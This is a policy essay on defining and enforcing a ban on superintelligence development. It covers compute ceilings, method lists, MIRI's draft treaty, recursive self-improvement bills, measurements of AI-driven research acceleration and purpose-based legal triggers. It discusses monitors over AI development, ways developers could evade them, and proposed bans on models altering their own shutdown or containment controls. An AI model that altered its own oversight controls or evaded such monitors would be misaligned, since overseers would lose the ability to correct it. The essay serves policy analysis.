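Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that no automated check of this kind can work. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people.

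The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program T and input I, whether T will finish or run forever. A new program could run T on I, in isolation, and then do something harmful, so that it causes harm only if T finishes. Checking this new program with a perfect harm checker would reveal whether T finishes, which Turing proved impossible in general, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

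Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this to almost any question about behaviour. If a property depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived.

These results apply to a checker that must be right about every possible program, but enforcing a ban only requires answers about particular systems under particular conditions. Testers can always determine whether a given model breaks into a given test network within 10,000 steps by running it for that long. The test doesn't show what would happen at step 10,001 or on a different network, but the ban can define the offence by the test result.

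The results also don't rule out checking an ordinary neural network. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes running, and that an input of fixed size has a finite number of possible values. A checker could in principle try them all, but an input of just 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values, far too many to test. An agent that runs in a loop may never finish, but a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps removes that obstacle.

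Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the claim about recognising superintelligence. Fox suggests that if ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent even if the answers were the same. If so, intelligence depends on speed as well as outputs, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties. This doesn't prove that a program could recognise intelligence, since some properties outside the theorem are undecidable too, so the question stays open until somebody defines intelligence precisely. Alfonseca and colleagues would reply that existing methods for proving things about software work only on highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligence useful enough to cure diseases couldn't be so restricted. That is a serious objection to proving a superintelligence safe, but a ban is meant to stop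 development before anyone needs such a proof.

A monitor could also accept some mistakes to avoid others, by rejecting every system that its developer hasn't shown to be harmless. A developer could show this by, for example, building the system only from parts with proven properties. Mathematically, any checker that always gives an answer and never passes a harmful program must reject some harmless ones. Melo and colleagues describe another conservative design, in which a filter examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any system that always finishes, but somebody has to write the filter's rule for recognising harm, and Melo and colleagues admit that this is the main difficulty.

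A compute ceiling avoids Rice's theorem because it limits how much arithmetic a program does, not what the program computes. A meter can count operations as they happen and cut the power when the total reaches the limit, so no one has to predict whether a run will pass 10²⁴ FLOP.

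## Banning methods, architectures and lines of research

A compute ceiling doesn't stop a dangerous system that needs less compute than the limit, so a ban could also restrict the methods developers use. Drafters could forbid a list of methods, or forbid every method except those on an approved list.

### Forbidden lists and approved lists

Suppose a rule forbids transformers in any training run above 10²² FLOP. Transformers are distinguished by attention, a calculation that compares each word with the words before it to work out which of them matter. A monitor that searched developers' code for attention would miss Mamba, a 2023 language model design that keeps a running summary of the text instead. The word "transformer" is also open to dispute. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos et al., 2020) showed that, with a simplified kind of attention, engineers can write the same model either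 as a transformer or as a recurrent network, the older family that includes the LSTM.

The drafters could instead forbid gradient-based training, in which software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. Nearly all modern neural networks are trained this way, including weather models and spam filters, so the rule would stop a great deal of harmless work. It might still miss evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the parameters and move toward the ones that score well. OpenAI researchers used evolution strategies to train game-playing networks in 2017. A judge might accept the mathematical argument that the random changes amount to an estimate of the gradient, but a program that checked for the usual gradient calculation would not detect this kind of training.

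The table compares a chatbot and a weather model, both ordinary transformers, with a hypothetical successor to today's language models that uses neither attention nor gradients.

| Rule for runs above 10²² FLOP | Chatbot, 10²³ FLOP | Weather model, 10²³ FLOP | Successor, 10²³ FLOP | Successor, 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformers | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| No gradient-based training | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
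| Approved methods only | Allowed if listed | Allowed if listed | Stopped | Never checked |

The approved list stops the larger successor even though nobody foresaw it, because the monitor only has to check whether the method is on the list. For the same reason, it also stops every harmless new method. A meteorologist who finds a better way to feed satellite images into a model has to wait for a reviewer, and so does an engineer who finds a way to save electricity.

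How much research the list blocks depends on how detailed its entries are. An entry as broad as "transformer trained with gradients" permits most of the improvements in data and post-training that have made recent models so capable. An entry that specifies an exact version of the training code lets the monitor recognise that code by its fingerprint, but it also makes fixing a bug a violation. A workable entry would probably specify the model's design and training procedure while letting scientists change its size and subject matter, and someone would have to write one for each field.

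MIRI's draft uses an approved list for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but nobody checks smaller runs. A successor that needed only 10²¹ FLOP could be trained on 16 unmonitored H100s in about 18 hours.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not be robust if an approach other than deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) succeeded, because they expect such approaches would probably need far less computing. Their candidates include systems inspired by the brain, fast genetic algorithms and the hand-written logic of early AI. They also point out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist. A list of methods for large training runs can't cover methods that don't need such runs, so the draft agreement also restricts research.

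### What drug laws did about new molecules

Drafters could also forbid anything sufficiently similar to the listed methods. American drug law has worked this way since 1986. Before then, a drug generally became illegal only when the government listed it, and underground chemists sold slightly altered versions of fentanyl faster than officials could list them.

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act treats an unlisted substance as a listed drug if it is meant for human consumption and passes two tests. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest categories. It must also have a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. Most courts require both tests, but the statute's layout let prosecutors argue that meeting one was enough. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge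 in Colorado noted that this reading could make alcohol and caffeine illegal drugs.

The law covered substances that a plain list would have missed. Prosecutors used it against sellers of 1,4-butanediol, an industrial solvent that the body converts into the sedative GHB, and later against sellers of the stimulants known as bath salts.

But chemists have no agreed measure of how similar two molecules are. In *Forbes*, expert witnesses disagreed about whether the structure of a substance called AET was substantially similar to that of two listed hallucinogens, and the judge held that the law was too vague to apply to AET. Other courts have upheld the law for other substances, often leaving juries to decide between chemists who disagree. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the substance was legally controlled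 or that it had the features that made it an analogue.

A clause on AI methods "substantially similar" to listed ones would have the same problem, and a monitor can't call expert witnesses. In 2018 the government took a more exact approach to fentanyl, banning every molecule that differs from it by any of five specified kinds of change. Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. A program can check whether a molecule fits that description without judging similarity. The drawback is that the rule also covers molecules that don't act like fentanyl.

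Drafters could define a family of AI methods in the same way, for example as any network that results from replacing a transformer's attention with another way of combining information from different words. That definition would cover Mamba but not a fundamentally new approach, just as the fentanyl rule doesn't cover the nitazenes, an opioid family with a different structure that began to spread around 2019. Analogue rules work against people who make small changes to escape a list, but a new paradigm is a large change. Dropping the structural test to catch it would turn the rule into a capability trigger.

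### MIRI's Article VIII

Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, whatever the method. It lists four categories:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs;
- ways of spreading training over many sites that would let somebody build a superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute limits;
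- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The two categories about chips have no minimum size, so a design that saved 1 percent of a chip's electricity would qualify. The category about training methods has one, but "significantly" and "dramatically" would need numbers before a monitor could apply them. Even with numbers, nobody may know how much a method will save until someone has tried it on a large model. The draft permits research on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities, but such research can be hard to distinguish at first from research that does. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation between languages, so a reviewer at the time could easily have classed it as a better translation program.

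A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor *controlled* research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent *prohibited* research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. The division could move work from one class to the other and change the categories themselves.

Scher and colleagues compare this with the American law on nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, unless the government releases it. The law therefore works like an approved list, with information prohibited by default. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish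 the principle of the hydrogen bomb.

On the forum where MIRI's staff presented the draft, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had defended fuzzy definitions of AGI, welcomed it as a serious attempt but questioned the boundary. Benson-Tilsen summarized the treaty as setting up a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and then bans it, and offered several deliberately rough alternatives. One would ban a system if other researchers could copy it into a different field and have it work well there. Another would make researchers explain why their work was promising, and reject it if the reasons weren't specific to their field. One of the drafters replied that they didn't yet have good answers on the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on them.

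Of these ideas, the copying test is the closest to something a machine could run. An inspector could retrain a declared protein model on ordinary text, within a fixed budget, and measure the result. But transformers work well in almost every field, so the test would ban any scientific model that used one. Testing an unfamiliar method would also require the inspector to do the research that the treaty prohibits.

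The draft relies mostly on people to enforce Article VIII, through interviews, auditors in high-risk organisations, whistleblower protection and checks on where researchers work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical. They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have basic technical knowledge. An automated monitor could scan publications and shared code, but it can't detect a better algorithm when someone first thinks of it.

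### Banning recursive self-improvement

Counting researchers helps less if AI does the research. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which creates an even better one, and so on. Lawmakers have started to treat RSI as something to prohibit in its own right. Representative Greg Casar, a co-sponsor of the wider American ban bill, has called for lawmakers to "Ban RSI". The Institute for Law & AI has proposed a bargain on RSI between the United States and China.

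In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna announced the Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would ban recursive self-improvement and models that alter their own main goals, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). Both bans would last until the federal government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity. Independent auditors would work inside every leading lab, and employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties.

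A ban on changing shutdown controls is fairly easy to enforce automatically, because engineers can lock the relevant files and record every attempt to alter them. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is much harder to define precisely. Read strictly, Conitzer's definition requires a chain of at least two generations, so a monitor couldn't confirm a violation until the second had begun. A developer could also stay outside the definition by having one employee approve each new model. A looser reading covers any AI that helps build its successor, which the leading companies already have. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company released its coding tool.

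Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what "self" means in that term. If Claude writes a program that filters training data, and engineers use the filtered data to train a new model, Claude has not changed its own parameters. A ban on models that improve *themselves* might therefore miss the usual way AI speeds up AI research. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, also considers how to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and asks which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

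The share of work that AI does is a poor dividing line. Having AI changes what work a company does, according to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If engineers have AI write thousands of minor programs because doing so now takes little effort, the AI's share rises even if the important research goes no faster. A company could also lower the share by having people retype the AI's suggestions.

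Some members of Congress would rather measure AI self-improvement before restricting it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the federal government track it. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development deliberately.

### Whether AI already "greatly accelerates" research

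The wider American bill bans, among other traits, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Several measurements from autumn 2026 help test whether that phrase could work as a trigger.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. The team used Anthropic's version of a general index of test scores to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

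Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

That attribution matters for a legal limit. Suppose the law defined "greatly" as a doubling caused by AI. AI would account for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the increase in pace, so Anthropic would be at 1.72 times its old pace and within the law. If the law counted all acceleration, Anthropic would be at 1.9, still below the limit, but the confidence interval includes values above it.

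Faster AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speed-up. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. People could have produced the same acceleration by inventing a better training method.

Anthropic's safety policy has a numerical threshold, and people dispute whether the company has reached it. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice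 as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thought it already had.

#### What exactly is going faster

Cotra's main argument is that researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each supplied half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

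Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so if computing stays fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, and tripling output takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's rough final estimate is ten times the labour.

Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, which fits. However, METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's code figures provide indirect evidence. The company says its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models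 to these figures and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

"Greatly accelerate" could therefore mean a tenfold or a twofold change at the same company in the same month, depending on whether the law measures researchers' work or the resulting models.

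#### Google DeepMind and TasteVal

Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), which covered Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment. A month later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. A trigger based on companies' own descriptions would have produced opposite results in October and November.

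METR and Google measured companies, but the American bill bans systems with the capacity to accelerate research. A model could have that capacity even if its owner used it badly or lacked the chips for experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks, is closer to what the bill describes. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so the test measured research judgment more than coding skill. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

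| Source | What it measured or estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | Pace of progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| METR, all developers | Pace of progress with rivals' models included | 1.4 times |
| Google DeepMind | Pace of its own progress | No significant speed-up |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Efficiency of one model's experiments | 2.3 times the best expert's |
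| Kwa | Researchers' output, from coding agents alone | More than 2 times |
| Cotra | Researchers' labour | About 10 times |

A test like TasteVal is the easiest of these to automate, because inspectors could run it on any model without reading a company's plans. But its eight tasks are a small sample, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities of this kind are getting harder to measure.

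Measuring the pace of a company's AI R&D takes far more access than a monitor would normally have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so the public can't check most of the case. Under a US–China agreement on recursive self-improvement (RSI), each country's inspectors would need to see that kind of evidence at the other's companies.

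These findings also weaken MIRI's draft, which lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues accepted this because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that governments would have to control inference as well as training once AI could substantially automate AI development. If METR is right about the 80 percent, AI is already contributing substantially to AI research, and a ban on human research would not stop that contribution.

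The most practical trigger for a monitor is probably an event rather than a rate. Developers could give each AI agent its own account, and the monitor could block agents from starting or changing a training run without a named person's approval. It could also cap the computing that agents may use for experiments. Neither rule requires a definition of RSI. But people may approve whatever the agent proposes, and the cap would restrict research less as the agents improved. The models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that rate the same cap would allow sixteen times as much research after a year.

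## Using the developer's purpose in the definition

A compute ceiling, a capability test and a list of methods all leave out the developer's purpose, which may be the main difference between a harmless project and a forbidden one. Two companies could rent the same chips and run the same training code on the same text, one to build an assistant for tax accountants and the other as a step toward superintelligence. A law that banned only the aim of building a superintelligence would still allow the tax assistant. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI companies now openly say they want to surpass people at all cognitive tasks, but the companies would presumably stop saying so if that aim became a crime.

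### How the chemical weapons treaty uses purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, solved a similar problem with chlorine, which disinfects drinking water but also killed soldiers in the First World War. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. The convention therefore allows police to use tear gas on rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare.

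Under the condition about types and quantities, it isn't enough for owners to declare a good purpose. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of some ballpoint inks, but it can also be made into mustard gas in one step. A pen factory could plausibly keep a few drums of it. If inspectors measured the factory's tanks and found enough for fifty years of pens, they would have good reason to doubt the owner's explanation.

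The criterion also covers chemicals invented after diplomats wrote it. The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. The chemical doesn't have to resemble a known weapon, whereas American analogue law covers a new drug only if it resembles a listed one. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the convention's lists. It still counted as a chemical weapon, and governments added its family of chemicals to the lists afterwards.

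The Chemical Weapons Convention needs lists because inspectors can't visit every site that holds something poisonous, and a chemical sample doesn't reveal what its owner intends. Under Article II, these lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for verification. The World Trade Organization describes Schedule 1 as chemicals that have a history as weapons or otherwise pose a high risk, and that have little or no permitted use. According to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the convention, governments must keep all toxic chemicals to peaceful purposes, but routine inspections concentrate on plants that make the scheduled ones.

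The convention also uses numbers where purpose would be hard to prove. A plant that makes a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product of permitted work doesn't count as a weapons factory if the chemical is at most 3 percent of its output and inspectors have access. The convention combines a broad ban based on purpose with narrower lists and amounts that inspectors can check.

### Why AI is harder

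An AI version of the criterion might allow large training runs only for permitted purposes, and only if the data, methods and amount of computing were consistent with those purposes. A monitor could check this without knowing what anybody intended. If a customer declared a weather model and then loaded 15 trillion tokens of web text, the declaration would be false.

The check would be much less useful for general assistants. A water company needs a limited amount of chlorine, but a company that sells an office assistant can always benefit from a more capable model. It could train the most capable model in the world and truthfully declare that it wanted a better product. Any amount of data and computing would be consistent with that purpose, so the condition about types and quantities would exclude nothing.

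A developer can also create a dangerous system without meaning to, whereas nobody makes a tonne of nerve agent by accident. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Scher and colleagues note that this wording isn't meant to stop anyone from making such a weapon accidentally, but that a superintelligence treaty must prevent accidental development. Their ban on activities that materially advance toward a superintelligence therefore applies whatever the motive.

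Finally, a model's purpose can change after training without any change to the model. The owner of a tax assistant could start using it for AI research with exactly the same parameters.

### What a court and a machine can infer

Courts infer intentions from what people did and said. In drug cases, for instance, prosecutors often cite scales and small plastic bags as evidence that the accused meant to sell. A monitor would have to rely on similar evidence, but before any trial and without most of a court's powers.

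| Evidence | What a court can do | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Order the company to produce them and question the people who wrote them | Compare the plans it receives with the work on the chips |
| Messages | Hear witnesses explain jokes, slang and context | Read millions of them quickly and flag suspicious ones |
| Code | Ask experts what the program was for | Check that the declared code is the code that runs |
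| Spending | Examine contracts, bonuses and promises to investors | Flag purchases that don't fit the declared project |

A developer's purpose can be hard to infer from code. The training code for a language model adjusts the model to reduce its errors in predicting text, whether the developer wants a tax assistant or a superintelligence.

Messages reveal more, but they are easy to misread. A language model searching them for signs of a forbidden aim would flag many at any organisation that studies how to prevent superintelligence, because the staff often discuss the subject. People pursuing a forbidden aim would learn to describe their project as something permitted, such as an office assistant. An AI system could also interview employees, but unless the law made lying to it a crime, they would have less reason to tell the truth than a witness under oath.

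Looking for purpose also greatly reduces privacy. Police usually need some ground for suspicion before a judge lets them read a person's messages. A monitor triggered by purpose would have to scan everybody's messages, including those about illness, pay and legal advice, to identify suspects.

Proposed laws would already require a good deal of access without any inquiry into motives. Reason (2025) describes a US Senate bill that would make developers of advanced AI give the energy secretary their code, training data and model parameters on request. The data that developers submit under MIRI's draft might include medical records, bank details and trade secrets, so the draft calls for supervised, logged access and bars inspectors from removing storage devices. Reading private messages to establish a developer's purpose would be a further intrusion. It would be easier to justify if investigators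 could do it only after finding something measurable, such as an undeclared training run.

### Intent, recklessness and strict liability

Laws can treat the developer's state of mind in several ways. Suppose inspectors approve a ten-day run on 2,000 H100s because the customer expects 55 percent utilisation, which would give 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The chips reach 60 percent instead, and the run uses 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over MIRI's ceiling.

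If prosecutors must prove intent, the customer is innocent. But the drafters have to specify what a person must intend to be guilty. A meteorologist who deliberately trains a weather model above the ceiling intends to exceed the limit, but does not intend to build a superintelligence. A law that required intent to build a superintelligence would not cover the meteorologist, or any company that could present its project as a better office assistant.

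Recklessness is a lower standard. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they knowingly take a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The managers would be reckless if they ignored a warning from the customer's engineers that the run would probably pass 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason. An earlier summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, described penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. In criminal law, an attempt normally requires intent. The summary lists prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

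Recklessness would be easier to prove for some parts of the bill than for others. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Developers estimate the number of operations before they start training, so a court could fairly easily decide whether they knew they might reach the threshold. A court would find it much harder to decide whether they knew a new model might be able to automate AI research, because experts disagree about such predictions.

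Developers' own statements about risk might be used against them. According to Scher and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. That estimate concerns AI in general rather than any particular training run, but a prosecutor would surely quote it. Executives who expected this would stop discussing the risks, and some companies might avoid testing their models so that they could claim not to have known the dangers. A legal duty to test, with a separate penalty for failing to do so, would remove that excuse.

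Under strict liability, the developer's state of mind doesn't matter. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernández calls strict liability essential for an AGI ban and cites European product liability law, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every possible care. Out-Law reports that a British legal taskforce also thinks strict liability could apply to AI harms under product liability rules. These examples are mainly about who pays for damage, though, and making a company pay for an honest mistake is much easier to defend than imprisoning an engineer for one.

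Under the American export controls that Hernández cites, officials can fine a company for an unlicensed export regardless of its intent, but a prison sentence requires a wilful violation. The same division would make sense for an AI ban.

A presumption is a compromise in which the authorities prove one fact and the court assumes another. Courts in Singapore, for example, presume that anyone caught with more than 2 grams of pure heroin meant to traffic it, unless the accused proves otherwise. The table shows how each treatment applies to the customer and the meteorologist.

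| What makes the developer liable | Chips ran faster than expected | Managers ignored a warning | Weather model deliberately over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to build a superintelligence | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Intent to exceed the limit | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Recklessness about the limit | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |
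| Presumed aim of superintelligence | Liable unless rebutted | Liable unless rebutted | Liable unless rebutted |

### MIRI's presumed aim

MIRI's draft places its presumption directly under the definition of superintelligence. If AI development lacks explicit authorisation from the technical body and violates the limits in Article IV, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." Since Article I forbids seeking to develop a superintelligence, an unauthorised training run over the compute limit also breaches the treaty's central promise.

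A good argument for the clause is that a developer with an innocent reason to exceed the limit can ask permission first, so failing to ask is some evidence of a bad purpose. The clause also spares governments a long dispute about motives while a dangerous run continues.

But a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is weaker evidence of a developer's purpose than possession of 2 grams of heroin is of intent to sell. Heroin has few uses, and police know roughly how much a user takes, whereas a training run of that size could produce a weather model. The clause has no provision for rebutting the assumption about purpose, so a monitor that applied it literally would treat the assumption as final.

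The scope of the clause is also unclear. Inspectors authorised the customer's run on an estimate of 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the text doesn't specify whether the authorisation covers the unexpected excess. It also doesn't specify whether the clause applies to a hospital that trains a model with 2 × 10²² FLOP and forgets to report it. The hospital has broken a rule in Article IV but is far below the 10²⁴ ceiling. If "limits" means any threshold that requires approval, the hospital would be presumed to have been trying to build a superintelligence.

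Article I commits the parties to a dispute process meant to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions", which seems the natural place to rebut the assumption. The parties are governments, so the customer might depend on its own government to argue the case. The technical body could perhaps authorise the run after the fact, but the United States or China could veto its decision. A laboratory with excellent evidence might therefore fail to clear itself because one of those two countries distrusted the laboratory's government.

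The draft includes a more lenient procedure for runs that a government itself discovers. The government must report and halt the run, and work may resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft should specify that a prompt report suspends the assumption. Otherwise, a government that discovered an accidental violation would have a reason to hide it.

The rebuttal should rely on facts about the system, because developers can't easily prove what they didn't intend. The meteorologist could show that the model was trained only on satellite and temperature records and couldn't process language. Inspectors could check this from the code, the data and the saved checkpoints. The chips could stay off while an independent panel heard from the developer directly and decided by a fixed deadline. A company that had trained a general language model would find it much harder to rebut the assumption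 this way, which is probably what the drafters would want.

The presumption would be less suitable for criminal trials. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors could have taken this to mean that the prosecution didn't have to prove intent. An American law that used MIRI's presumption to imprison people would probably fail in court for the same reason.

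### Where purpose belongs

The developer's purpose is more useful for deciding penalties and exemptions than for triggering a stop. A monitor can halt a customer's run at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without knowing why the run exceeded it, and if the reason was innocent, the customer has lost some time. A court can later question witnesses, which the monitor can't do, and decide whether anybody deserves a fine or prison.

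The developer's purpose suits decisions about exemptions because applicants volunteer the evidence. A laboratory that wants permission for a large medical model has good reason to explain its plans, so the monitor doesn't need to search its messages. The monitor can then check the laboratory's data, code and computing against its declaration. MIRI's draft allows a presumption of approval, under which the technical body would normally approve certain kinds of work between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

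The best argument for including purpose is that a trigger that ignores it must also cover a lot of harmless work. Without the general purpose criterion, the Chemical Weapons Convention would have had to ban chlorine or allow it as a weapon. Exemptions only partly solve this, because people with harmless projects have to identify themselves, apply and wait. A chemical company, by contrast, can buy most toxic chemicals for ordinary use without asking international inspectors. Small laboratories would suffer most from the paperwork and delays, and some would abandon their projects.

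At 10²⁴ FLOP, this burden may be tolerable, since few projects need that much computing. But if the ceiling has to fall as methods improve, it will affect many more scientists who have no interest in superintelligence. That is a strong reason to grant exemptions quickly and generously, but purpose is still not a workable trigger, because the developers it is most important to stop may sincerely believe they are building a useful product.

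## Exempting narrow AI and scientific computing

The largest AI models in biology already exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, although they can't hold a conversation or write a computer program. One of them, Evo 2, is a model of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe training its 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of genetic code. At six operations per parameter and token, this comes to

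6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The true figure may be higher, because the formula omits arithmetic that grows with input length, and Evo 2 trained on sequences of up to a million letters. Training took several months on more than 2,000 H100s, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*.

Biohub's *ESM3* reports that training ESM3, a protein-design model, took slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP. A more exact figure is 1.07 × 10²⁴, which is 7 percent above the ceiling. Honest estimates of training compute often differ by more than that, so whether ESM3 is legal could depend on who makes the estimate.

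Weather and driving models take much less compute to train. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of Google's own chips, which could have performed at most 2.1 × 10²² FLOP in that time. Companies that build self-driving cars publish little, but the British company Wayve trained the core of GAIA-1, which generates realistic driving video, on 64 older NVIDIA chips for 15 days, using at most 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

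A supercomputer can also pass 10²⁴ operations without training anything. An exascale machine performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it reaches that total in 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, would need under nine days at its benchmark speed, although most real simulations run more slowly. Both estimates count 64-bit operations, and converting these to 16-bit equivalents, as MIRI's draft does for training, would cut the time to two or three days.

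| System | Operations | Position under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| GAIA-1, core model | At most 2.6 × 10²² | May need approval |
| GraphCast | At most 2.1 × 10²² | May need approval |
| Exascale simulation, 12 days | 10²⁴ | Allowed, on a monitored machine |

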